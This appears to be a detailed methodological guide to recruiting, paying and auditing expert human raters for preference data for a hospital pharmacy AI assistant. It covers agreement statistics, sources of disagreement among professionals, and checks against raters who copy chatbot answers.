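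Raters' own claims to expertise may also be a poor guide to their skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in the English language got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students who had studied the language got 80.8%, although English was not their first language. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform's description of expertise was too vague to pick out people trained in linguistics. The students may also have been more motivated, so the study can't show how much of their lead came from training.

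Poor labels may not be worth collecting. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human labels can improve them. None of these comparisons involved training one model on expert labels and another on lay labels, so they can't show how much safer the expert-trained model would be. The case for experts is still strong for pharmacy doses, because a rater who can't recognise a wrong dose can't penalise it.

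### Recruiting and preparing raters

HelpSteer3-Preference is the best-documented large collection. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and Wang and colleagues set entry requirements by field:

| Part of the data | Entry requirement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| General | No specialist qualification | 18,638 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | A degree in a relevant subject | 4,918 |
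| Code | Work experience in software engineering | 8,857 |
| Languages other than English | Fluency in the language | 8,063 |

Three to five people judged each item independently. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models, and both contractors took steps to enforce the ban. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment for part of the raters' high agreement, though they also removed the items raters disagreed on most and the ratings furthest from the others.

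NVIDIA's project offers little guidance for work where mistakes are dangerous, because the company told raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. It also limited them to free public websites, but a pharmacist needs the hospital's own guide and drug references that often require a subscription.

Smaller projects have been more selective. OpenAI required the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks to have at least four years' experience and to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test of AI judges on medical questions with images, used three registered general practitioners with four to five years' experience and trained them on a written guideline before they began.

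For the pharmacy assistant, a current licence and recent hospital work are sensible minimum requirements. A trial should then decide who gets the job, because a licence doesn't show that someone will look up a dose when a fluent answer seems right. The trial pairs need known correct answers, and some should set a polished, dangerous answer against a plain, safe one. A short trial is a weak filter:

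| Trial | Share of raters who pass if they are right 95% of the time | Share who pass if they are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs, pass mark 9 | 91% | 38% |
| 40 pairs, pass mark 36 | 95% | 8% |

At five minutes a pair, the longer trial takes a little over three hours, and the developer should pay candidates for that time. The trial also trains candidates if they see the correct answers and the reasons for them afterwards. Developers can also use good performance to identify senior staff. For GDPval, OpenAI's researchers promoted experts who consistently produced good tasks to review the work of others, and later promoted the best reviewers to lead the rest.

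Raters need enough time to complete every step on the sheet, including looking up the dose. Paying them by the hour instead of by the item means they don't earn more by hurrying.

The ban on chatbots matters because pharmacists could paste the question into a language model and copy its verdict. The developer would then be paying a professional's wage for an AI judge's label, and three raters who used the same model would share its mistakes.

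### Pay, conflicts of interest and the market in 2026

Most AI companies find professional raters through brokers. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruited bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and paid some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

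These top rates are a poor guide to typical earnings. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, a figure that comes from the company. That is about $133 each, less than one hour's pay at $150 an hour. Most contractors must therefore work short hours or earn much less than the advertised maximum.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the work as well paid but precarious. Its workers include professionals facing layoffs, recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find jobs, and full-time workers who rate answers in their off-hours. A pharmacist who rates answers after a hospital shift is tired, which is a good reason to limit session length. Contractors who leave take their training with them. The headline of a column in Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can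 That Last?* (2026), also raises doubt about whether the work will continue.

The cost depends on how long each judgement takes. If each of the pharmacy assistant's 30,000 judgements takes five minutes, the work takes 2,500 hours and costs $375,000 at $150 an hour, before the broker's fee. At an hour each, as in GDPval, it would cost $4.5 million. Lawyers' time can cost more. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour, although many worked unpaid.

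Conflicts of interest can bias labels in one direction. A pharmacist who receives fees from a drug's manufacturer may prefer answers that recommend the drug. An employee of the developer may favour its newest model, and contractors who believe they are training their own replacement may mark it down. The developer can ask raters to declare such interests, avoid assigning them affected items, and hide which model wrote each answer. Even after Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from GDPval's files, raters could still have guessed the source, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. For the pharmacy assistant, the developer can reduce this risk by taking both answers in most pairs from the same model.

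## Measuring agreement and finding out why raters disagree

Three pharmacists judge each of the assistant's comparisons, so the developer can measure how often they give the same label. The developer can use this agreement rate to roughly estimate the error rate, and patterns in the disagreements can help in deciding whether to change the questions, the instructions or the raters. To interpret the agreement rate, the developer has to know how much agreement chance alone would produce and which labels were included in the calculation.

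### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose a pharmacist and a colleague judge the same 200 comparisons:

| | Colleague chooses A | Colleague chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist chooses A | 80 | 28 |
| Pharmacist chooses B | 30 | 62 |

The raters agree on 142 of the 200 items, or 71%, but some of this agreement is luck. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why raw figures from different studies are hard to compare. Raters who pick at random agree half the time with two options but only a third of the time with three. Raters also agree more often when one label is much more common than the others.

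Cohen's kappa corrects for both:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. The pharmacist chose A 54% of the time and the colleague 55%, so they would agree by chance on 0.54 × 0.55 + 0.46 × 0.45, or 50.4%, of comparisons. Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.42. If the two err independently and equally often, a label from either is worth roughly 42% of an error-free one.

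Published scales label ranges of kappa with words such as "fair" or "excellent", but the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one scale and "poor" on two others.

### When harmful answers are rare

The same two pharmacists then mark 1,000 answers as safe or harmful:

| | Colleague flags harm | Colleague passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist flags harm | 5 | 15 |
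| Pharmacist passes | 15 | 965 |

They agree on 970 answers, or 97%, but a colleague who passed every answer without reading it would have agreed with the pharmacist on 98%. The two raters each flag 2% of the answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.1%, and kappa is only about 0.23. The 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, from about 0.06 to 0.41, because they both flagged so few answers.

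For the hospital, a more useful figure is the positive agreement, which covers only the flags. If both raters flag a answers, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them flags, it is

2a / (2a + b + c) = 10 / 40 = 25%

When one pharmacist flags an answer, the other agrees only a quarter of the time. If every flag is right and the pharmacists miss harmful answers independently, each catches a quarter of them. That means the 1,000 answers contain about 80 harmful ones, and both pharmacists missed about 45. But if only the 5 answers that both flagged are harmful, the other 30 flags are false alarms. The rate of harmful failures could be 8% or 0.5%. The developer can't determine which from any agreement statistic, so someone has to check the answers against the dosing guide.

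Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two examiners who checked 60 dogs for an eye abnormality before breeding. The examiners agreed on 88% of the left eyes, but they rarely failed a dog, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers kept agreement at 88% but rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77.

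An adjusted version of kappa, equal to twice the raw agreement minus 1, removes this effect. It gives 0.77 for the real left eyes too. For the two pharmacists it gives 0.94, which would hide how rarely they agree about harm. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting such figures in addition to kappa. For safety labels, the developer should always include the positive agreement.

### Graded scales and missing ratings

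Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a scale from 1 to 5 it counts a 4 against a 5 as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, usually the square of the distance between the two grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

A 1 against a 5 then counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. This suits a scale of how severe an error is, but it suits graded preferences less well. On a scale from −3 for "A is much better" to +3 for "B is much better", "slightly A" against "slightly B" is a distance of 2, the same as "slightly B" against "much B", but only the first disagreement reverses the training label. A developer that trains only on which answer won should also calculate plain kappa for the direction of the choice.

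Both forms of kappa compare two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of raters, for missing ratings and for different kinds of scale:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is calculated from pairs of ratings of the same item, and the expected disagreement from pairs drawn at random from all the ratings. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four people sort 12 items into five categories, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. One item is excluded because it has only one rating, so there is nothing to compare it with. Alpha is 0.74 if the categories are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

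For the two pharmacists, alpha is almost identical to kappa. The two measures differ more when one rater is stricter than the other, because kappa's expected agreement is based on each rater's own habits, while alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement.

| Measure | When to use it | In the pharmacy project |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | As a first look, together with how common each label is | Any yes-or-no or A-or-B question |
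| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, labels with no order | Which answer is better |
| Positive agreement | One label is rare and important | Whether an answer could cause serious harm |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered grades | How severe an error is |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Three or more raters, or a pool in which each rater sees only some items | All 30,000 judgements together |

### Agreement with one's own earlier labels

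A rater who sees the same comparison twice may choose differently the second time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this in a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

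Some participants who changed their minds may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the opposite choice, and the numbers are small. Still, nobody was better placed to judge those answers, so not knowing what the user wanted can't explain the changes.

The developer can compare how often raters match their own earlier labels with how often they match each other's. If pharmacists match their own labels 72% of the time and each other's 71% of the time, most of their disagreement is momentary inconsistency, and more labels will average it out. If they match their own labels 95% of the time but each other's only 71%, they are applying different standards, and the hospital has to choose one. Raters who remember an item will tend to repeat their answer, so the developer should wait a few weeks before repeating items and mix them, unmarked, into new work.

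### Agreement is not correctness

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* treats agreement between raters as a measure of reliability and agreement with a known correct answer as a measure of validity. Raters can share mistakes, so reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

Raters who agree less often can be more accurate. Suppose two pharmacists always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is better 70% of the time. They agree on every comparison, and kappa is 1, but 30% of their labels are wrong. Two other pharmacists look up each dose, and each independently errs 15% of the time. They agree on only 74.5% of comparisons, with a kappa of about 0.49. A developer that selected raters by agreement would keep the first pair, which makes twice as many mistakes.

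### How filtering raises the figures

Agreement depends on which items the raters judge. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) had clinicians rate 288 answers about diabetes, half from a chatbot and half from other clinicians. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. For a single rater, this was 0.27 across all the answers, but 0.15 for the chatbot's alone and 0.05 for the clinicians' alone. Part of the overall figure probably came from differences between the chatbot's answers and the clinicians' answers.

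Filtering has a stronger effect because it selects items and labels for their agreement. Suppose five raters choose between A and B by tossing coins. At least three will always choose the same option, so if the developer keeps only the three most similar labels for each item, agreement is perfect, with a kappa of 1, even though half of the labels are wrong. Discarding disputed items has the same effect. Three raters tossing coins are unanimous on a quarter of items, and if the developer keeps only those, agreement is again perfect.

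About 1,000 people scored the helpfulness of single answers for HelpSteer2, a public NVIDIA data set. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that weighted kappa rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after improvements. Some of these, such as clearer guidance on awkward cases, could have made the raters themselves more consistent. But the company also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three most similar of up to five scores. The published figures don't separate these effects. The researchers then dropped answers with widely spread scores, which raised kappa to 0.791. In all, filtering removed about half of the annotations.

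A companion data set provides a cleaner test, because the researchers filtered a fixed set of labels without any rater changing a judgement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters choose the better of two answers and say how much better it was. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw choices. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped the 10% of comparisons that still had a wide spread. It reached 0.878 when they also dropped comparisons whose average was close to zero.

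Wang and colleagues used similar filters for HelpSteer3-Preference, the later collection with specialist raters, so its kappa of 0.890 is weak evidence that specialists agree with each other more than other raters do.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored the labels that NVIDIA had excluded from HelpSteer2. They calculated each rater's preference from the difference between the rater's two helpfulness scores, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, a separate data set in which four people judged each pair and could declare a tie, the weighted kappa was 0.268.

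| Data set | What the figure compares | Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Choice between two answers, ties allowed | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difference between two helpfulness scores | Excluded labels restored | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score of one answer | Initial collection | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score of one answer | After quality control | 0.706 |
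| HelpSteer2-Preference | Choice between two answers | All usable labels | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Choice between two answers | After all filtering | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Choice between two answers | After filtering | 0.890 |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. A difference between two scores contains the errors in both, which may be why 0.389 is lower than 0.465. Even so, all the raw figures are below 0.5 and all the filtered ones are above 0.7. A developer predicting how well two new raters would agree on a new question should use the raw figures.

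Filtering may still improve training. The same language model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on the much larger HH-RLHF, although the two data sets also differ in their prompts and answers. But in hospital work, filtering can remove the label that matters most. If only one of five pharmacists notices a misplaced decimal point, keeping the three most similar labels discards the only correct one and makes agreement look perfect. The developer should calculate agreement before removing any labels, and publish how many it removed and the rule it used.

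### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues also looked into why raters disagreed. Raters preferred different answers, at least one of them strongly, in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 such disagreements in each data set, then sorted 50 new ones from each by cause, allowing several causes per disagreement.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
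|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers instead of asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with each other about which causes applied (kappa 0.58 to 0.59).

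Most of the causes of disagreement in the table are easier to deal with in a pharmacy than in general chat, because the hospital can set rules for length, format and technical level. Disagreements about errors are different, because two raters with the same preferences can still disagree if only one of them notices a wrong dose.

Zhang and colleagues' reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not fix this. A developer therefore can't rely on a reward model's scores to show which questions divided the raters, and has to keep each rater's labels.

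### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

The largest analysis of disagreement among professionals is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). HealthBench is the OpenAI test whose rubrics the ORBIT researchers used as examples. OpenAI had physicians judge whether a model's answer to a medical conversation met a given criterion, such as asking for missing information. Each judgement was either "met" or "not met". The paper analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each of which pairs one answer with one of 34 criteria.

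Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore only about 0.37, close to the raw figures for general chat, even though each question was narrow.

OpenAI's researchers had suggested several causes, including ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty and tolerance of risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each one mattered. They first divided up the variation in the labels:

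| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician: some are stricter than others across all cases | 2.4% |
| The criterion: some are harder to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Neither | 81.8% |

The 81.8% includes both disagreement among physicians and real differences between answers, since some answers meet a criterion and others don't. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of each share. The variance among physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for around 60% of the variation in labels, which leaves about 23 of the 81.8 points for differences between answers that physicians agreed on.

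Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for anything that would predict disagreement itself, mostly without success:

- Which criterion the physicians applied explained only 4–7% of it.
- Leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.
- No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably, and physicians did not seem to disagree less within their own specialty. However, the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each physician judged.
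- Criteria that called for value judgements produced slightly more disagreement, but this explained about 1% of it.
- A program that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion did only a little better than guessing.

Physicians split more often on borderline answers than on clearly good or bad ones. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the same votes to measure both an answer's quality and how much physicians disagreed about it.

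The most useful finding concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by kind of uncertainty. More information could resolve some of it, as when a user left out a fact or phrased a question ambiguously. The rest was medical uncertainty, where the evidence itself is unclear.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with none (95% confidence interval) |
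|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

A second set of tags, which recorded whether a question gave enough context, showed a similar result. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough. Genuine medical uncertainty may cause little disagreement because physicians can agree that an answer should state it.

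Borgohain and Mariathas note that the kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but its practical effect could be larger than that figure suggests. If every question with resolvable uncertainty had produced disagreement at the 13.2% rate, the overall rate in these cases would have fallen from about 19% to 13%, removing nearly a third of the disagreements. This estimate is probably optimistic, because questions that lack context may also differ in other ways, including the criteria that physicians apply to them. Nobody tested it by adding the missing facts and asking physicians to judge again.

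In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians gave a judgement, so when they disagree, the data don't show which view is unusual. No physician judged the same case twice, so the researchers can't separate lasting differences of opinion from passing inconsistency. They suspect inconsistency matters a good deal, and cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline condition, only 53% of the time.

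### When experts apply different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found a much larger role for the individual expert than HealthBench did, which might suggest that professionals share a standard and differ mainly over details. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The most lenient gave a higher rating than the strictest in 52% of cases and a lower one in only 15%.

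Their ratings for professional boundaries differed most. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 because few of them reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The strictest gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the most lenient gave a 4.

Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.20, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than ratings drawn at random from the pool would. A constant gap between two raters' standards is enough to push alpha below zero. The result therefore doesn't mean the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders, since a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 is hardly ranking them.

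The rating format probably explains much of the contrast with HealthBench, since raters have less room to apply a personal standard when they judge a specific criterion than when they rate "boundaries" from 1 to 5. The study had only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common such large gaps are.

### Tracing disagreement to its cause

Before collecting most of its labels, the developer can run a pilot in which all the pharmacists judge the same items and later judge some of them again. About 300 repeated judgements would measure self-agreement to within roughly 5 percentage points. At five minutes each and $150 an hour, they would cost $3,750, about 1% of the cost of the full set of judgements.

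The pilot should include questions that leave out an important fact, because real pharmacists will ask such questions. Adding the missing fact to every question would raise agreement, but the assistant would then get no practice in asking for it. The developer should add only the facts that users would normally supply, and tell raters how to judge answers in which the assistant asks for the others.

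| Pattern in the pilot | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists often contradict their own earlier labels | Haste, fatigue or answers of nearly equal quality | Shorten sessions, allow more time and offer a "no difference" option |
| Pharmacists repeat their own labels but differ from one another in a consistent direction | Different standards | Have the hospital choose a rule and add it to the instructions |
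| Disagreements cluster on questions that lack a fact | Each pharmacist assumes something different about the patient | Add the fact, or say how to judge an answer that asks for it |
| Disagreements cluster on one criterion | Unclear wording | Rewrite the criterion with an example on each side of the line |
| Pharmacists rarely flag the same answers as harmful | Missed errors or false alarms | Check every flagged answer, and a sample of the others, against the dosing guide |
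| One pharmacist disagrees with all the others | That pharmacist is careless, or is the only one looking up doses | Compare everyone's labels with the dosing guide before removing anyone |

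## Checking raters and labels during collection

Checking labels in batches is cheaper than checking them all at the end, when the developer may have paid for all 30,000 judgements before it learns that one pharmacist never opened the dosing guide, or that the software stored some choices backwards. Lambert describes a small contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the supplier delivers a batch every week for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to throw out more of the data from them. On the same schedule, 25 pharmacists could make all 30,000 judgements for the pharmacy assistant if each made 200 a week, which is about 17 hours' work.

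Most of the checks below are standard practice, but there is little evidence of how much each one helps. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) compared the methods used in 591 publications that introduced text data sets with the advice in the literature, and found that few studies had measured how any single method affects label quality. The reason to use several checks is that each can expose a fault the others would miss.

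### The audit procedure

| Step | Fault it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot batch: all raters judge the same difficult items before the main work | Unclear instructions, missing documents, too little time | Faults that come later, from fatigue or boredom |
| Check items: items with a known correct label, mixed unmarked into the work | Raters who lack knowledge or don't look things up | Errors on kinds of question the check items don't cover |
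| Hidden repeats: the same item again, weeks later | Guessing and unsteady standards | Mistakes a rater makes every time |
| Swapped answer order | A habit of choosing the first or second answer | Other habits, such as choosing the longer answer |
| Blind second ratings of a random sample | The overall error rate | Rare faults, and errors the second rater shares |
| Adjudication: senior experts settle disputed items | Gaps in the instructions, and slips by one rater | Errors on which all the raters agree |
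| Weekly tracking of accuracy | Drift, a gradual change in how raters judge | Errors that were there from the start |
| A log of every change to the instructions | Labels that follow different rules | Changes that raters adopt informally among themselves |

Klie and colleagues suggest including as many difficult cases as possible in the pilot, because if a rule fails halfway through the project, the developer may have to collect earlier labels again. They also warn that managers who test their own instructions can rely on knowledge they never wrote down. The pilot should therefore include pharmacists who did not help write the instruction sheet.

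Hidden repeats work best when the two answers appear in the opposite order the second time. A pharmacist who always picks the first answer would look consistent if the order stayed the same, but would reverse every choice if it changed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design when people rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters on overall similarity was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37), so raters who are consistent with themselves may still apply different standards from one another. Leaving the repeats out of the training data, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, keeps those comparisons from counting twice.

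Experts can be more consistent in their overall ratings than in the errors they mark. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had an Italian and a German expert each judge narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen, then judge the same descriptions again. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.72 and 0.80 for overall quality, but the errors they marked overlapped by only 53% and 56% on average. A hospital should therefore measure how often pharmacists repeat both their answer to the safety question and their choice of the better response.

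Software should randomise the order of the answers in ordinary work too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an interface that always listed the correct answer first for one set of questions. People chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice sets, where the order was random. The paper tests this as a possible position bias, but people may instead have known some of the answers, and the fixed order makes it impossible to separate the two explanations.

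The developer should calculate how often each pharmacist chooses the answer shown first, because opposite habits cancel out in the group total. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while three AI judges favoured it, one of them in more than 60% of comparisons. Individual people could still have had strong habits in either direction. Over 400 comparisons, a pharmacist with no such habit will usually choose the first answer between 45% and 55% of the time.

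For the blind second ratings, a senior pharmacist judges a random sample without seeing the first label, because approving a colleague's choice is easier than making one's own. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculate that if 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, inspecting 100 labels gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points, and inspecting 200 gives 2.75. If 18% of the pharmacists' labels are wrong, 200 second ratings give a margin of about 5 points. That sample would also include only about four comparisons with a harmful answer, so the developer needs a separate sample of comparisons in which a pharmacist, or a program that checks doses, has flagged an answer.

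A developer that only has to accept or reject a batch can inspect fewer labels by using sequential sampling, a method from manufacturing in which the inspector checks items one at a time and stops once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated it on a set of film reviews with 2% wrong labels, aiming to accept batches with 2% error and reject those with 5%. Sequential sampling took 155 inspections on average, compared with 305 for a sample of fixed size. The saving shrinks if the true error rate lies between the two limits, and the method doesn't estimate that rate.

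Adjudication can be expensive. If three pharmacists each err independently on 18% of 10,000 comparisons, they will split on about 4,400. Reviewing each split once, at five minutes per review and $150 an hour, would cost about $55,000. The pharmacists would also agree on the wrong answer in about 60 comparisons, or more if they tend to make the same mistakes. Adjudicating only the splits would miss these errors, so adjudicators should also review some unanimous items.

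The log should record the old and new wording of each changed instruction, the reason for the change, and when each pharmacist began using the new wording. If the hospital decides in the third week that an answer asking about kidney function should rank above one that gives a dose with a caveat, the labels from the first two weeks will contradict the later ones. The developer can use the log to find the affected comparisons and have pharmacists judge them again.

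### How many check items a rater needs

Suppose a pharmacist has to get at least 16 of 20 check items right. If the pharmacist is right with probability p on each one, independently, then

P(pass) = sum over k from 16 to 20 of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

A pharmacist who is right 70% of the time passes about 24% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time fails about 4% of the time. Keeping the pass mark at 80% and adding items reduces both mistakes:

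| Check items | Pass mark | Right 70% of the time: passes | Right 80% of the time: passes | Right 90% of the time: fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 24% | 63% | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 8% | 58% | 1% |
| 100 | 80 | 2% | 56% | 0.1% |

With 100 items, both mistakes become very rare. But a pharmacist whose accuracy is exactly 80% still passes a little more than half the time, so the developer should set the pass mark well above the lowest accuracy it can tolerate.

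Twenty check items per pharmacist are too few for a weekly alarm. If all 25 pharmacists are right 90% of the time, about one of them will fail each week by chance. A running total for each pharmacist works better, with everyone's results combined to look for drift. With 500 check items a week across the group, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, so a fall from 90% to 85% would stand out. If the whole group gets worse in the same week, the cause is probably a new instruction or a change in the assistant's answers, whereas haste or tiredness is more likely if only one pharmacist does.

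The assistant's mistakes will change as it improves, so the developer should keep making new check items from its latest answers. Otherwise pharmacists may go on catching old mistakes while they miss new ones.

Twenty check items a week add 10% to the pharmacists' work, or about $37,500 over six weeks. The cost is much higher if each item takes an expert an hour, as in GDPval. A hundred check items would then cost $15,000 per rater, or $375,000 for 25 raters, not including the cost of establishing the correct labels.

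The developer can save money by stopping each rater's test early. Suppose it wants no more than about a 5% chance of passing a rater who is right 70% of the time, and the same chance of failing one who is right 90% of the time. A fixed-length test needs about 40 items. A sequential test adds log(0.9 / 0.7), or 0.25, to the rater's total for each right answer and subtracts log(0.3 / 0.1), or 1.10, for each wrong one. The rater passes if the total reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Someone who makes no mistakes passes after 12 items, and raters who are right 70% or 90% of the time need roughly 20 to 25 on average. Narrower questions also save money. An expert can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, though that won't test their judgement of a whole memo.

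The answer key for check items can be wrong. If 10% of its answers are wrong, a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time will score only about 86%, because correct answers to those items are marked as mistakes. If several good pharmacists fail the same item, a senior colleague should look it up again before blaming them, since the developer needs to know whether the key is wrong or the pharmacists share a mistake. A new edition of the dosing guide can also make an old answer key wrong.

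Some check items have nearly certain answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical answers. In a preference task, the right label for such a pair is "no difference", but this tests only whether the rater is paying attention. A program can also create check items by planting errors in correct answers, such as changing 80 mg to 800 mg. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own, so a good score on them can overstate a pharmacist's accuracy. If pharmacists learn to recognise the check items or discuss them, the scores lose most of their value.

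### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

A rater who breaks the ban on chatbots and copies verdicts from a good one may pass the check items easily. The developer then can't account for the chatbot's mistakes, whereas it could have if it had chosen to use AI assistance itself.

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects.

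According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Another bans people who review other contractors' work from using AI to review or write feedback. It also bans AI detectors such as GPTZero as unreliable, and tells reviewers to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

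The evidence for the dismissals comes mainly from contractors who spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Two said that people had been fired or removed for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said they saw people using AI "all the time", but that doesn't establish how common it is.

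Two of the contractors had worked for the staffing firm Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. The spokesperson said the company immediately removes experts from a project when it confirms they have used AI for a task. The statement supports the contractors' account of the penalty but doesn't confirm any particular dismissal.

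Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They can check for the first two only if raters write something, rather than just choosing between A and B. According to internal documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), contractors summarise a ChatGPT user's request, then rate and critique the answers.

Shared mistakes are a more useful sign of cheating for comparisons. Two pharmacists who err independently on 18% of check items should both be wrong on about 3%, or 4 of 120. If both copy a chatbot that errs on 10%, they will both be wrong on 12. Pharmacists who trained together may also share mistakes, so the overlap is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating.

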